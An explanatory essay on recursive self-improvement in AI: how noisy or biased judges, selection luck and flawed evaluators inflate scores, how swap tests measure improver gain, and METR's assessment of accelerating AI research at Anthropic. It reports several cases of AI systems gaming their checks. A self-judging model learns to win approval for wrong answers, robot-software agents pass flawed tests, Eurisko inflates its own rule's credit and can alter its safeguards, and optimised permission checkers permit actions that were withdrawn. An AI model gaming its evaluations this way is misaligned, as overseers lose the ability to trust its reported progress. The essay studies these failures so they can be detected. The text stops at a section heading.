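Chojecki advises developers whose training has stalled to strengthen the verifier rather than the generator. In Go, the rules determine the winner exactly, which helps explain how AlphaGo Zero became superhuman through self-play alone. When a language model judges its own answers, verification is about as noisy as generation, and by Chojecki's analysis self-correction typically fails to produce lasting improvement. Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the noise but not a bias they all share.

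The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that doesn't meet it may still improve. It also assumes that performance changes smoothly with small updates, which fits training weights better than rewriting code.

### Luck in the NanoGPT speedrun

People who compete to speed up AI training have had to write rules about luck. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) describes the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model must get its loss down to 3.28 nats on a fixed set of text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Between May 2024 and January 2025, the record fell from 45 minutes to under three.

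Two training runs with the same code usually end with slightly different losses. A contestant whose method reaches 3.281 on average could therefore rerun it until one run reached 3.28. The November 2024 rules, which BlinkDL reproduces in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, required only a loss of 3.28 and suggested aiming for 3.278 to be safe. By February 2025, contestants had to submit enough runs to show that their average loss was 3.28 or lower, at a significance level of 1 per cent.

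Suppose the losses of single runs have a standard deviation of 0.002. With eight runs, the average would have to be about 3.278 or lower to pass. With 32 runs, 3.279 would be enough. So contestants can use more runs to prove that a method with a smaller margin reaches the target.

Running every idea many times would take a lot of compute, so contestants screen them first. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes trying each idea once, which eliminated about a third of them, and then testing most of the others with eight runs each. The noise at that second stage was about 0.0014 nats, and smaller effects went undetected.

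The 1 per cent rule applies to each submission separately and doesn't account for attempts a contestant discarded. Among 100 methods that average exactly 3.28, about one would pass by luck. The number of attempts matters more now that AI agents can make thousands of them. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents made about 10,000 runs in roughly two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Results there must also meet a statistical threshold. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

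The agents tended to keep adding components to their training methods and rarely tried removing any. Prime Intellect then had them run ablations, removing one component at a time. For Claude's best method, the ablations and some further tuning saved about 20 more training steps, because some components had been slowing training.

A similar contest, whose rules appear in *record submissions*, requires a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, also at the 1 per cent significance level. A real improvement of 0.002 nats would not qualify, no matter how many runs supported it, but three such improvements submitted together could.

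### Twenty changes out of 700

Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses a much simpler promotion rule. An AI agent edits a training script, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model's validation score improves. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, about 20 of roughly 700 attempted changes survived. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by 11 per cent.

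The null-loop calculation assumes that the loop keeps every change that beats the best score so far. With 700 useless proposals and independent errors, the loop would accept about six on average and almost never as many as 20. Such luck could therefore explain some of the accepted changes, but it is unlikely to explain all of them.

The improvements also held on a model twice as deep as the one the agent used to select them, which is better evidence that the gain is real. This result supports the 20 changes as a whole. To find out which of them help, someone would have to remove them one at a time, as Prime Intellect's agents did.

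## How can a score rise without the system getting better?

Testing on more tasks reduces the effect of luck on a score, but it doesn't remove an error that recurs on every task. Suppose the invoice agent also writes short reports on each office's spending, and a language model scores them out of 100. If the model gives confident-sounding reports a few more points than they deserve, an improvement loop can raise the score by making the reports sound more confident, and scoring 10,000 reports instead of 60 won't make the error any smaller.

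### When the auditor shares the judge's bias

An audit on fresh tasks helps only if its grader doesn't make the same mistake as the judge. Chen and colleagues calculate how much a shared mistake matters. For a system *s* with utility *u*(*s*), let *b*(*s*) be the judge's bias, meaning the number of points by which the judge overrates the system on average. Leaving out random noise,

development score = *u*(*s*) + *b*(*s*)

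audit score = *u*(*s*) + λ*b*(*s*)

Here λ measures how much of the judge's bias the audit grader shares. It is 0 if the grader's errors are unrelated to the judge's, and 1 if the auditor uses the same judge in the same way. Subtracting the parent's audit score from the child's gives

audited gain = true gain + λ × (rise in *b*)

Suppose a child is truly 2 points better than its parent, and the judge's bias is 6 points higher for the child. The development score rises by 8 points. If λ is 0.5, the audit gain is 5 points, 3 more than the true gain.

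The bias can build up in small steps. If each accepted change adds half a point, 12 changes produce the 6-point rise, even if no single change looks suspicious.

Estimating λ requires scores from the judge, the auditor, and another grader whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as a program that checks the answers or a panel of experts. If experts put the gain in the example at 2 points, the judge overstated it by 6 and the auditor by 3, so λ is 0.5. This calculation assumes that all the scores are on the same scale and that the two biases are proportional, which may be only roughly true of real graders.

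### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that judges from different companies can share a bias. Zhou had the language model Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics questions and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the kind of answer it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low.

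On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that matched a hidden answer key went from 21 to 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded matches with an answer key instead of the judge's approval, the judge's scores did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method.

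Zhou then gave the same answers to other judges. They had played no part in the training, but they too accepted more of the wrong answers at the end than at the start:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% | 55% |

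Dividing each judge's rise by the model's own rise gives a rough λ for wrong answers of about 0.35 for Llama, 0.6 for Gemma and nearly 1 for Qwen3-8B. When all three families must agree, λ is still about 0.45. The table comes from one training run. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65 per cent of wrong answers at the end.

A judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. The gap reaches that limit when the judge accepts everything. In the main experiment, the gap reached 74 points out of a possible 79. On a different set of questions, where the model could reason step by step, it answered 84 per cent correctly and the gap was 9 points out of a possible 16. A judge's approval is therefore least reliable as evidence on tasks that a system mostly fails.

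Scores can also inflate without training. Zhou also had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and submit the one its own judge preferred. This widened the gap between the judge's verdicts and hidden test results to 59 points, from 20 when the model wrote just one program. The share of submitted programs that passed those tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. Training doesn't always inflate scores, either. With Gemma as both model and judge, inflation appeared in three of five training runs.

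Zhou nearly eliminated the false approvals by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing. The judge then accepted 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 per cent when it was told only to recompute each one. This works only if the judge can solve the problem and there is a definite answer to match. A weak judge of code did worse under this rule because most of its own solutions were wrong, and the rule doesn't suit the invoice agent's reports, which have no single correct text. Using a similar independent check as the training reward removed the false gain but left accuracy flat.

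### Passing every test and failing the task

An accurate test of one part of a system can still reveal little about the whole. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) describes AI agents that rewrote a simulated household robot's software for 123 rounds. The robot's main job was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, a task of about 15 steps. A change to one of its skills had to pass a replay of the failure it was meant to fix, then trials on new scenes and on a task that the agents never saw. The agents kept producing changes that passed, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

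Some of the gains were real but came at a point that the robot rarely reached. If a change raises the success rate of one step by Δ*p*, then

gain for the whole task = (chance of reaching the step) × Δ*p* × (chance of completing all later steps)

The value of an improvement depends on the rest of the system, as in Amdahl's law. Suppose a new skill raises the success rate of grasping by 20 percentage points, but the robot reaches the grasping step in only 5 per cent of attempts and completes the later steps in 10 per cent of the attempts that reach them. The success rate for the whole task then rises by only 0.1 points. In the real run, more than half of the fridge attempts failed at the first step. A grasping skill accepted in round 118 won its comparisons on unseen scenes, but the robot completed no tasks in the next five rounds.

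Other gains existed only in the scores. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a fixed distance of the arm's base. In hundreds of recorded successes, the object was within a millimetre of that limit, and the arm could not reach it when it then tried to grasp it. About two dozen changes passed only because they worked on replays of scenes the agents had already studied. The robot sometimes completed the easier task of getting an item into the sink, but mostly because it dropped the item, which happened to fall in.

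Wang argues that the agents' ability rarely limited the robot. In one skill, the agents had accumulated geometric rules with 33 adjustable thresholds to identify the top shelf. A language model that accepts images located the shelf correctly in all four recorded views that Wang tried, but a person had to suggest using that kind of model. Wang's report covers one long run without a control group, so it can't show how much better the robot would have done with a different evaluator.

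### False speed-ups and unearned credit

A measured speed-up is an improvement only if the faster program does the same job. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that writes kernels for graphics chips, and reported that many ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside programmers soon tested them and found that one kernel with a listed speed-up of about 150 times was actually about three times slower than the standard version. The evaluation had accepted incorrect code and scored its running time. Sakana acknowledged the flaw and revised its claims.

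A simple calculation can catch the most extreme cases. If the standard version runs at a fifth of the chip's maximum calculating speed, no program that does the same arithmetic on that chip can be more than five times as fast. A larger measured speedup must come from doing less arithmetic or from an error in the test.

The scores a system gives its own parts can also rise without any real improvement. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that applied rules of thumb and could invent new ones. It gave each rule a number for its worth, which rose when the rule helped to discover something valuable. One newly invented rule quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, although it had achieved nothing. Lenat found that Eurisko had raised the rule's worth because the rule was listed as a discoverer of ideas it had not helped to find.

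Ablation would have exposed the rule, because removing it would not have reduced the number of discoveries. Lenat found this kind of false credit hard to prevent, since Eurisko's rules could change any part of the program, including its safeguards. He eventually barred the rules from changing a small part of the code.

### An ordering of feedback signals

These cases suggest that some development signals are more reliable than others. In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, rank the signals from most to least reliable:

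| Signal | Examples | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checkers, type systems | The proven statement may not be the one that matters |
| Execution | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | A program can pass every test and still be wrong |
| Learned judge | Reward models, language models as judges | The judge may prefer plausible answers to correct ones |
| Self-assessment | A model's confidence, or agreement among its own answers | The loop can reinforce confident mistakes |

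Less reliable checks apply to a wider range of tasks. A proof checker can't assess a spending report, but a language model can always generate a confidence score for one.

The main support for the ranking is that loops with signals near the top have shown the strongest improvement. AlphaEvolve, for example, relies on running and timing code. The survey calls this link between signal and improvement a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". Researchers also tend to build loops where checking is easy. In a census by Tan and colleagues, 31 of the 45 self-improvement systems had a machine-checkable target. Tasks with checkable answers may also be easier to improve on for other reasons, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the signal.

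Controlled comparisons provide more direct evidence. Zhou's control runs changed only the reward, and accuracy rose when the reward came from the answer key but not when it came from the model's own judgment. Chen, Wang and Qu also cite an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and a single outside check in the third round made the answers start changing again. The experiment measured how much the answers changed, not how much they improved.

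A signal's rank doesn't determine how far to trust it. Sakana's kernels and the robot's skills both had execution feedback, the second-highest kind, and both produced false gains. Zhou's judge became far more reliable when it had to answer first, even though the language model stayed the same. The ranking also doesn't measure whether the goal is worth pursuing, so a loop with a perfect verifier can still work on a problem that no longer matters.

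### Gains that don't carry over

A child system can earn a higher score without exploiting flaws in the test and still be worse at what the test left out. Of the 114 studies that Chen and colleagues coded, 24 report development gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an audit. This is not a failure rate, because most studies don't report both development and audit scores. In six of the 24, the problem affected a baseline or some other version, not the proposed method.

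Gains on development tasks may carry over only partly to other tasks, or not at all. In one study of agent harnesses, the version that scored highest on its development tasks, at 92.8, scored 40.3 on unfamiliar ones, within a point of the original harness. A system for reading heart traces cut its error rate on development data from 39.6 to 21.3 per cent in three rounds. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when it got worse on three of them. Another system got worse at a skill it had already acquired, with its score on finance questions falling from 66.1 to 58.3 after another round.

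A coding agent called the Mendel Gödel Machine raised its score on its development tasks from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, a gain of 42.4 points. It also gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks it had not seen, so at least some of the improvement was real.

A change can also make a system depend on conditions that later disappear. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models speed up programs that check whether an action is permitted. The original programs looked up the permission for every request. A faster version could store the answer and look it up again only when a local record changed. This version passed all the initial tests because, at that stage, every change in permission also changed the local record.

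After four rounds, the researchers introduced permissions that someone could withdraw elsewhere in the system without changing the local record. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 took actions that were no longer permitted. Programs optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted actions instead, while those optimised by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did every original program. The programs that failed had become faster by relying on a fact that was no longer true.

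Further editing usually repaired the unsafe programs quickly, but in 22 of 48 searches the loop kept choosing an unsafe program because of its old score, even though the archive contained a correct one. When the loop retested the stored programs before continuing, all 48 searches ended with a program that passed the updated tests. Of these 48 programs, 43 were also fully correct on a separate set of tests.

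### Better now, worse at learning

A self-modification might even damage a system's ability to learn. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this mathematically. The system in the paper adopts any change that it can prove will immediately raise its utility. Unlike the Gödel machine, it doesn't compare the change with what it might find by waiting.

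The argument depends on capacity, or how many different patterns a family of models can fit. One standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose the invoice agent learns to recognise fraudulent invoices. Rules that flag every invoice above some amount have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single invoice either label but can't flag the smaller of two invoices and pass the larger. Lookup tables can reproduce any labels for any set of past invoices, so their VC dimension is infinite, and a table that fits the past perfectly may contain no information about the next invoice.

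If a model family has limited capacity, learning theory guarantees that with enough examples a model's error on past data will be close to its error on new data of the same kind, whatever the source of the examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that this guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of every model family the system could adopt. They also show that a system can lose the guarantee if its utility rewards both a good fit to past data and extra capacity, because it can keep adopting larger families, each with a higher utility than the last, until no number of examples would be enough.

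They propose a promotion rule with two conditions. The new model must stay within a capacity limit, and its error on separate validation data must be lower than the old model's by at least

2ε + τ

Here ε is the largest likely difference between a model's measured error and its true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The factor of 2 allows for a mistake in measuring the error of each of the two models. If ε is 3 points and τ is 1 point, the measured error must fall by 7 points. Since ε covers every model within the capacity limit, the loop can reuse the same validation data, provided its designers set the limit and thresholds before seeing that data.

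The result shows what could happen, not that current systems are losing their ability to learn. The proof of the damaging sequence relies on a utility that directly rewards capacity, though the guarantee can also fail without that reward if nothing limits capacity. A system can also lose a guarantee that covers every possible source of data and still learn well from real data. Large neural networks, for example, have enough capacity to memorise random labels, yet they often do well on new examples.

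### Six tests for one change

No single test exposes every kind of cosmetic change. The following six cover the main ones for a change that someone is considering adopting:

| Test | How to run it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural difference | Give parent and child the same inputs and compare their actions, outputs and running times | A change that has no effect |
| Held-out tasks | Compare them on enough tasks that played no part in any choice | A gain that came from luck or from selection among noisy scores |
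| Independent grader | Score the held-out answers with a grader whose errors are unrelated to the judge's | A gain that came from a flaw in the test |
| Total cost | Compare them at equal budgets, and count what the loop itself used | A gain that came from extra computation or human help |
| Regression | Repeat the tasks that the parent could do, under current conditions | Damage to something that used to work |
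| Transfer | Try new kinds of task and changed conditions | A gain too narrow for the intended use |

The test of behavioural difference usually takes the least work, so it makes sense to run it first. Eleven of the models that the agents added to Wang's robot in the final rounds had passed their admission tests, but the robot never used any of them. Logging which components ran would have been enough to find this, without a benchmark. The evaluator should also run the parent twice to see how much its behaviour differs when nothing has changed.

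Chen and colleagues report that 60 per cent of the 90 studies used held-out tasks, meaning evaluation tasks that had played no part in selection. The figure was 45 per cent in a random sample that a person also coded.

The independent grader needs to be checked on the child's answers, because a judge that was accurate before the loop may not be afterwards. Zhou's self-judge accepted correct answers 31 points more often than wrong ones at the start of training, but only 6 points more often by the end.

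Parent and child should have equal budgets, but whether the loop was worth running also depends on the resources spent on failed candidates and evaluations, and on how much work people did. During the robot's 123 rounds, people repaired the testing and memory software 113 times, or about twice for every accepted change from the agents.

The regression test should list each broken task, because a higher average can hide the loss of an important skill. The evaluator also has to rerun the test when conditions change. The permission-checking programs, for example, would have passed on the day the loop adopted them and failed after the new kind of permission arrived.

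A transfer test can also measure adaptability if the evaluator scores parent and child on a new kind of task before and after the same amount of practice. If the child scores higher than the parent before practice but lower afterward, it has gained utility on the new task but lost some of its ability to learn it.

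## Has the system become better at improving itself?

A child that passes all six tests is a better agent than its parent, but it may be no better at producing the next child. Chen and colleagues therefore separate claims about the product, meaning the finished system, from four claims about the process that made it:

- Accumulation means that gains build up from round to round.
- Repeatability means that the loop produces gains again when someone reruns it from the start.
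- Improver gain means that a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one would.
- Compounding means that the later improvers' advantage itself keeps growing.

A loop can repeatably produce a better product and accumulate gains even if its improver never changes. Only improver gain and compounding are about recursion in the strict sense, and Good's intelligence explosion would need compounding.

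### Why one run cannot settle it

The size of a gain depends on both the improver and the system it works on, because some systems are easier to improve than others. That system changes between rounds, so a larger gain in round 10 than in round 1 doesn't necessarily mean the improver has got better.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two states of a system, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver, early or late, can expect to gain 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. Suppose a run starts with the earlier improver working on A and ends with the later one working on B:

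| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (never tried) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (never tried) | 0.8 (observed) |

The later improver looks better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. Comparing only systems with equal scores would not help, because A and B already score the same. For instance, B might contain a complete retriever that fails because of one wrong line.

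More runs of the same kind don't solve the problem. In a loop that changes its improver only through its own edits, each state of the system tends to come with one improver. Chen and colleagues prove that if each state always comes with the same improver, the records would look exactly the same in a world where the choice of improver made no difference, however many times the loop runs. They call this the diagonal problem, because the runs fill in only the diagonal of a table with states as rows and improvers as columns.

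### The swap test

A swap test compares an earlier improver with a later one on the same starting system. The evaluator keeps a copy of the earlier improver, then gives both improvers identical copies of that system and the same budget. An audit compares the successors they produce. If the difference is too large to be chance, it must come from the improvers, because everything else was equal. Where the agent is its own improver, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evaluator could have an early agent and a late one edit fresh copies of the original agent.

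Tan and colleagues ran a swap test on MetaRSI-v1, which can also update its own improvement procedures. According to Chen and colleagues, Tan's team made two copies of one released system and let the original improver work on one and the updated improver on the other. With equal budgets and sealed data, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. The improver gain is the 2.3-point difference, because the 7.2 points alone would show only that the product got better.

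A swap test can also fail to show a clear difference. The researchers who built AIDE² compared an agent their loop had discovered with one people had engineered, using each as the improver in three runs from the same starting point. The two sets of runs ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

The audit needs an independent grader here too. MASS uses one model as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and its second generation beat its first in a swap test. But gains appeared in model judges' scores and not on two benchmarks that run the code. One of the two outside judges was also the model that had written MASS's synthetic tasks.

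It is also easy to transfer more than the improver. SwarmRSI, for example, starts new tasks with the research notes from earlier ones, and Chen and colleagues don't count this as a swap test because the notes include parts of solutions. The workplace experiment by Yu and colleagues raises a similar doubt. The improver did better with an inherited memory of past edits, but the memory may have helped it find good changes or simply contained changes it could reuse.

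The result of a swap test run from one starting system applies only to that system. A later improver might do better on a weak agent with obvious faults but no better on a strong one, so a general claim requires an average over a stated set of starting systems. To show compounding, researchers would have to repeat the test over a longer period and find that the later improver's advantage keeps growing.

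### Freezing the improver

Researchers more often compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Darwin Gödel Machine by having the original agent make every edit in the fixed run.

This comparison shows whether a developer should let the improver change. It doesn't establish that the final improver is better than the first, because the improvers in the two runs soon work on different systems. One early edit may make an agent much easier to improve, and every later improver in that run benefits from it. Repeating both runs averages out the luck of individual edits, but the improvers still work on different systems.

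### Three systems that edit their improver

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, is an early example from 2023. Eric Zelikman and colleagues began with a short program that prompts a language model for several improved versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores best. They then ran the program on its own code. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the program could get better only by using the model differently, for instance by keeping several promising versions and developing each one further.

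Zelikman and colleagues ran a swap test on STOP, giving the improver from each round the same held-out tasks and the same initial solutions. Chen and colleagues describe the result as mixed. The rewritten improver was better with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. STOP is therefore evidence that a program can improve its own improver, but only if the model that writes the edits is good enough.

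The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how a self-improvement loop chooses which agents to modify. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high scores, but an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, together called a clade, and rates the agent by the share of attempts that succeeded.

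Suppose agent P solves 30 of 60 tasks, and its descendants succeed in 100 of 300 attempts. Agent Q solves 24 of 60, but its descendants succeed in 150 of 300. P's clade has a success rate of 130/360, or 36 per cent, and Q's has 174/360, or 48 per cent. The loop would tend to choose Q as the next parent, although P itself solves more tasks.

This measure reflects an agent's skill as an improver better than the agent's own score does, but it doesn't isolate that skill. Each agent is both the improver and the code that its children start from, so Q's descendants may do well because Q edits well or because its code is easy to build on. Someone can choose Q as a parent without knowing which explanation is right, but they need to know before claiming that Q is a better improver.

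Choosing parents by their descendants' performance also doesn't guarantee gains on other tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine paper compares that system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using both to evolve agents on the same coding tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, which wasn't used to evolve either agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent lost 3.4 points and the Mendel Gödel Machine's gained 10.0. The winning system's developers ran the comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful.

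A hyperagent can edit more of its own improvement process than the Darwin Gödel Machine can. It is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both agents, including its own instructions. Its developers compared runs with an editable meta agent to runs with a frozen one to test whether editing the meta agent helps over a whole run.

The researchers who evolved the hyperagents also tested them on new kinds of task. Chen and colleagues do not count this as a swap test, because the evolved task agent was transferred along with the meta agent. A higher score on the new tasks could come from either part. Pairing the evolved meta agent with the original task agent would have separated their effects.

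### What the same budget could buy without the loop

Even if letting the improver change helps, a simpler use of the same resources might help more. The simplest alternative is best-of-*N* sampling, in which the original agent attempts each task *N* times and a checker picks the best answer. Suppose an agent has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task, its attempts are independent, and a test recognises a correct answer. With five attempts, its chance of success is

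1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

An evolved harness that solved 45 per cent of tasks in one attempt would look much worse than this, but it would reach 95 per cent with five attempts of its own.

The search for the new harness also used resources. Suppose it cost as much as 1,000 attempts. If the agent will do only 100 tasks, the same money would buy ten extra attempts at each, and the original agent would solve 98 per cent of them. If it will do 10,000 tasks, the money would buy one extra attempt for every ten tasks, which would help very little. So an automatically evolved harness may fail to beat plain sampling at an equal total budget unless people use it a lot, in which case it may beat it easily.

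Real agents gain less from repeated attempts than this calculation implies. An agent that always solves the same 30 per cent of tasks gains nothing from trying the others again. Many tasks also lack a reliable test, so even when one attempt is correct, nobody can tell which one it is. An evolved harness can help in both cases, by letting the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before or by making its first attempt correct more often.

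Other fair baselines are a fixed improver that makes the same number of proposals and a larger search that starts from the original system. Researchers should state what they held equal, because two loops that make the same number of proposals can use very different amounts of computation. Among the studies that claim a better improver, Chen and colleagues found one whose loop beat OpenEvolve, another program that evolves code, at equal compute, and one whose loop beat LLaMEA, a similar program, with the same number of tokens. These results favour the new loops over older ones but don't show that they beat plain sampling.

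### How often researchers run the right test

Although 60 per cent of the 90 studies in the census used held-out tasks, only 22 per cent audited two or more runs of the whole loop, and 73 per cent reported a single run or did not give the number. A single run can be misleading. MedForge-RSI fixed its configurations in advance and found that the best result from one run often failed to repeat with other random seeds.

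The gap is wider for claims about the improver. Of the 90 studies, 26 claim a better one, and they support the claim in different ways:

| Comparison | Studies | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test with matched budgets | 4 | Whether the later improver is better from that start |
| Swap test without stated matched budgets | 3 | The same, unless one improver had more resources |
| Changing improver against frozen improver | 7 | Whether letting the improver change helps over a run |
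| Other comparisons | 9 | Usually whether some other adaptive part, or the whole method, helps |
| None | 3 | Nothing about the improver |

The proposed method did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons, but researchers may be less likely to publish or emphasise comparisons that they lose. Three of the four matched swap tests favoured the later improver, and STOP's result was mixed. Even among eight better-known works that claim a better improver, only STOP has a matched swap test.

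The census counts are more reliable for improver comparisons than for most other items, because an independent coder checked all the improver comparisons but nobody individually checked most of the other codes. An AI assistant had proposed the initial codes and made many mistakes. When a third reader settled 177 disagreements between the assistant and a human coder, the human was right in 174. In the random sample that a person coded, 14 per cent of self-described recursive systems had audited reruns, a lower share than in the full census.

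### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

AI companies also use their models to build better models, but people are a large part of the system doing the improving. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including results for unreleased models.

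The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, where a more capable model is more likely to succeed on any given benchmark. Analysts can therefore compare models that took different tests. To detect acceleration, they fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the later slope by the earlier slope.

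With the break at October 2025, the index rises 1.9 times as fast after the break as before it, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's overall judgment that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

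The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's technical report on that model, gave a ratio of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October. Based on public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at their old pace.

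METR also warns that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The ratio depends on the assumption that a ten-point gain represents as much progress at the top of the scale as it does lower down.

### Does the doubling conflict with Anthropic's own figures?

Anthropic's automation index measures who does the company's AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic rated the work with its own models, so the ratings need an independent check.

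The 26 per cent can't be converted directly into a speed-up. By Amdahl's law, if the work Claude led used to take 26 per cent of the total time and now took none, the whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude's share does take some time, which would lower the figure, but Claude also assists with the rest, which would raise it. Staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from assistance rather than fully autonomous work, so a low automation index is compatible with a doubled pace.

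Anthropic also estimated in its August risk report that AI assistance made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi.

These estimates compare the pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR's doubling compares it with Anthropic's past pace, so the pace can double even if AI makes research less than twice as fast. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without that contribution the pace would be 1.2. AI therefore makes research 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. The figure would be higher if it included the help that AI already gave before October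 2025.

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the August report put the central estimate just below two and said the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that report's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

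Estimates of individual productivity gains are much larger. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do, for example if they all have to wait for the same computers.

Staff also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that the code is no more verbose, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

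### A better improver or an easier problem?

None of these figures comes from a swap test, so the diagonal problem applies to Anthropic too. The index compares last year with this year, but the staff, the assistants and the models they work on all changed in between. The faster pace could come from better assistants, or from a new training method that made many easy gains possible.

The second explanation has a precedent. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures relative to a single straight trend from 2023 onward. The speed-up seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This can happen without a system getting better at improving itself.

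METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. A swap test would give more direct evidence. Anthropic could randomly assign comparable teams to use either the newest Claude or last year's, give them the same starting model and computing budget, and audit the models they produce. Running this test on whole models would be very expensive, but running it on single research projects would cost much less.

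Compounding is harder to establish because the gain from better assistants would have to grow over time. METR saw no significant limit on algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. But its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident about them.

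Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster, and promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks.

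## Does self-improvement need all three capabilities?

The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score with edits that showed no sign of being targeted, and Anthropic's models have improved quickly while people still did part of the work. Both cases cast doubt on the claim that a self-improving system needs self-representation, diagnosis and a way to recognise real gains. The claim could mean that without these capabilities improvement stops, that it becomes less efficient, or that it continues only while someone outside the system provides the missing capabilities.

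### Why a fixed loop might stop working

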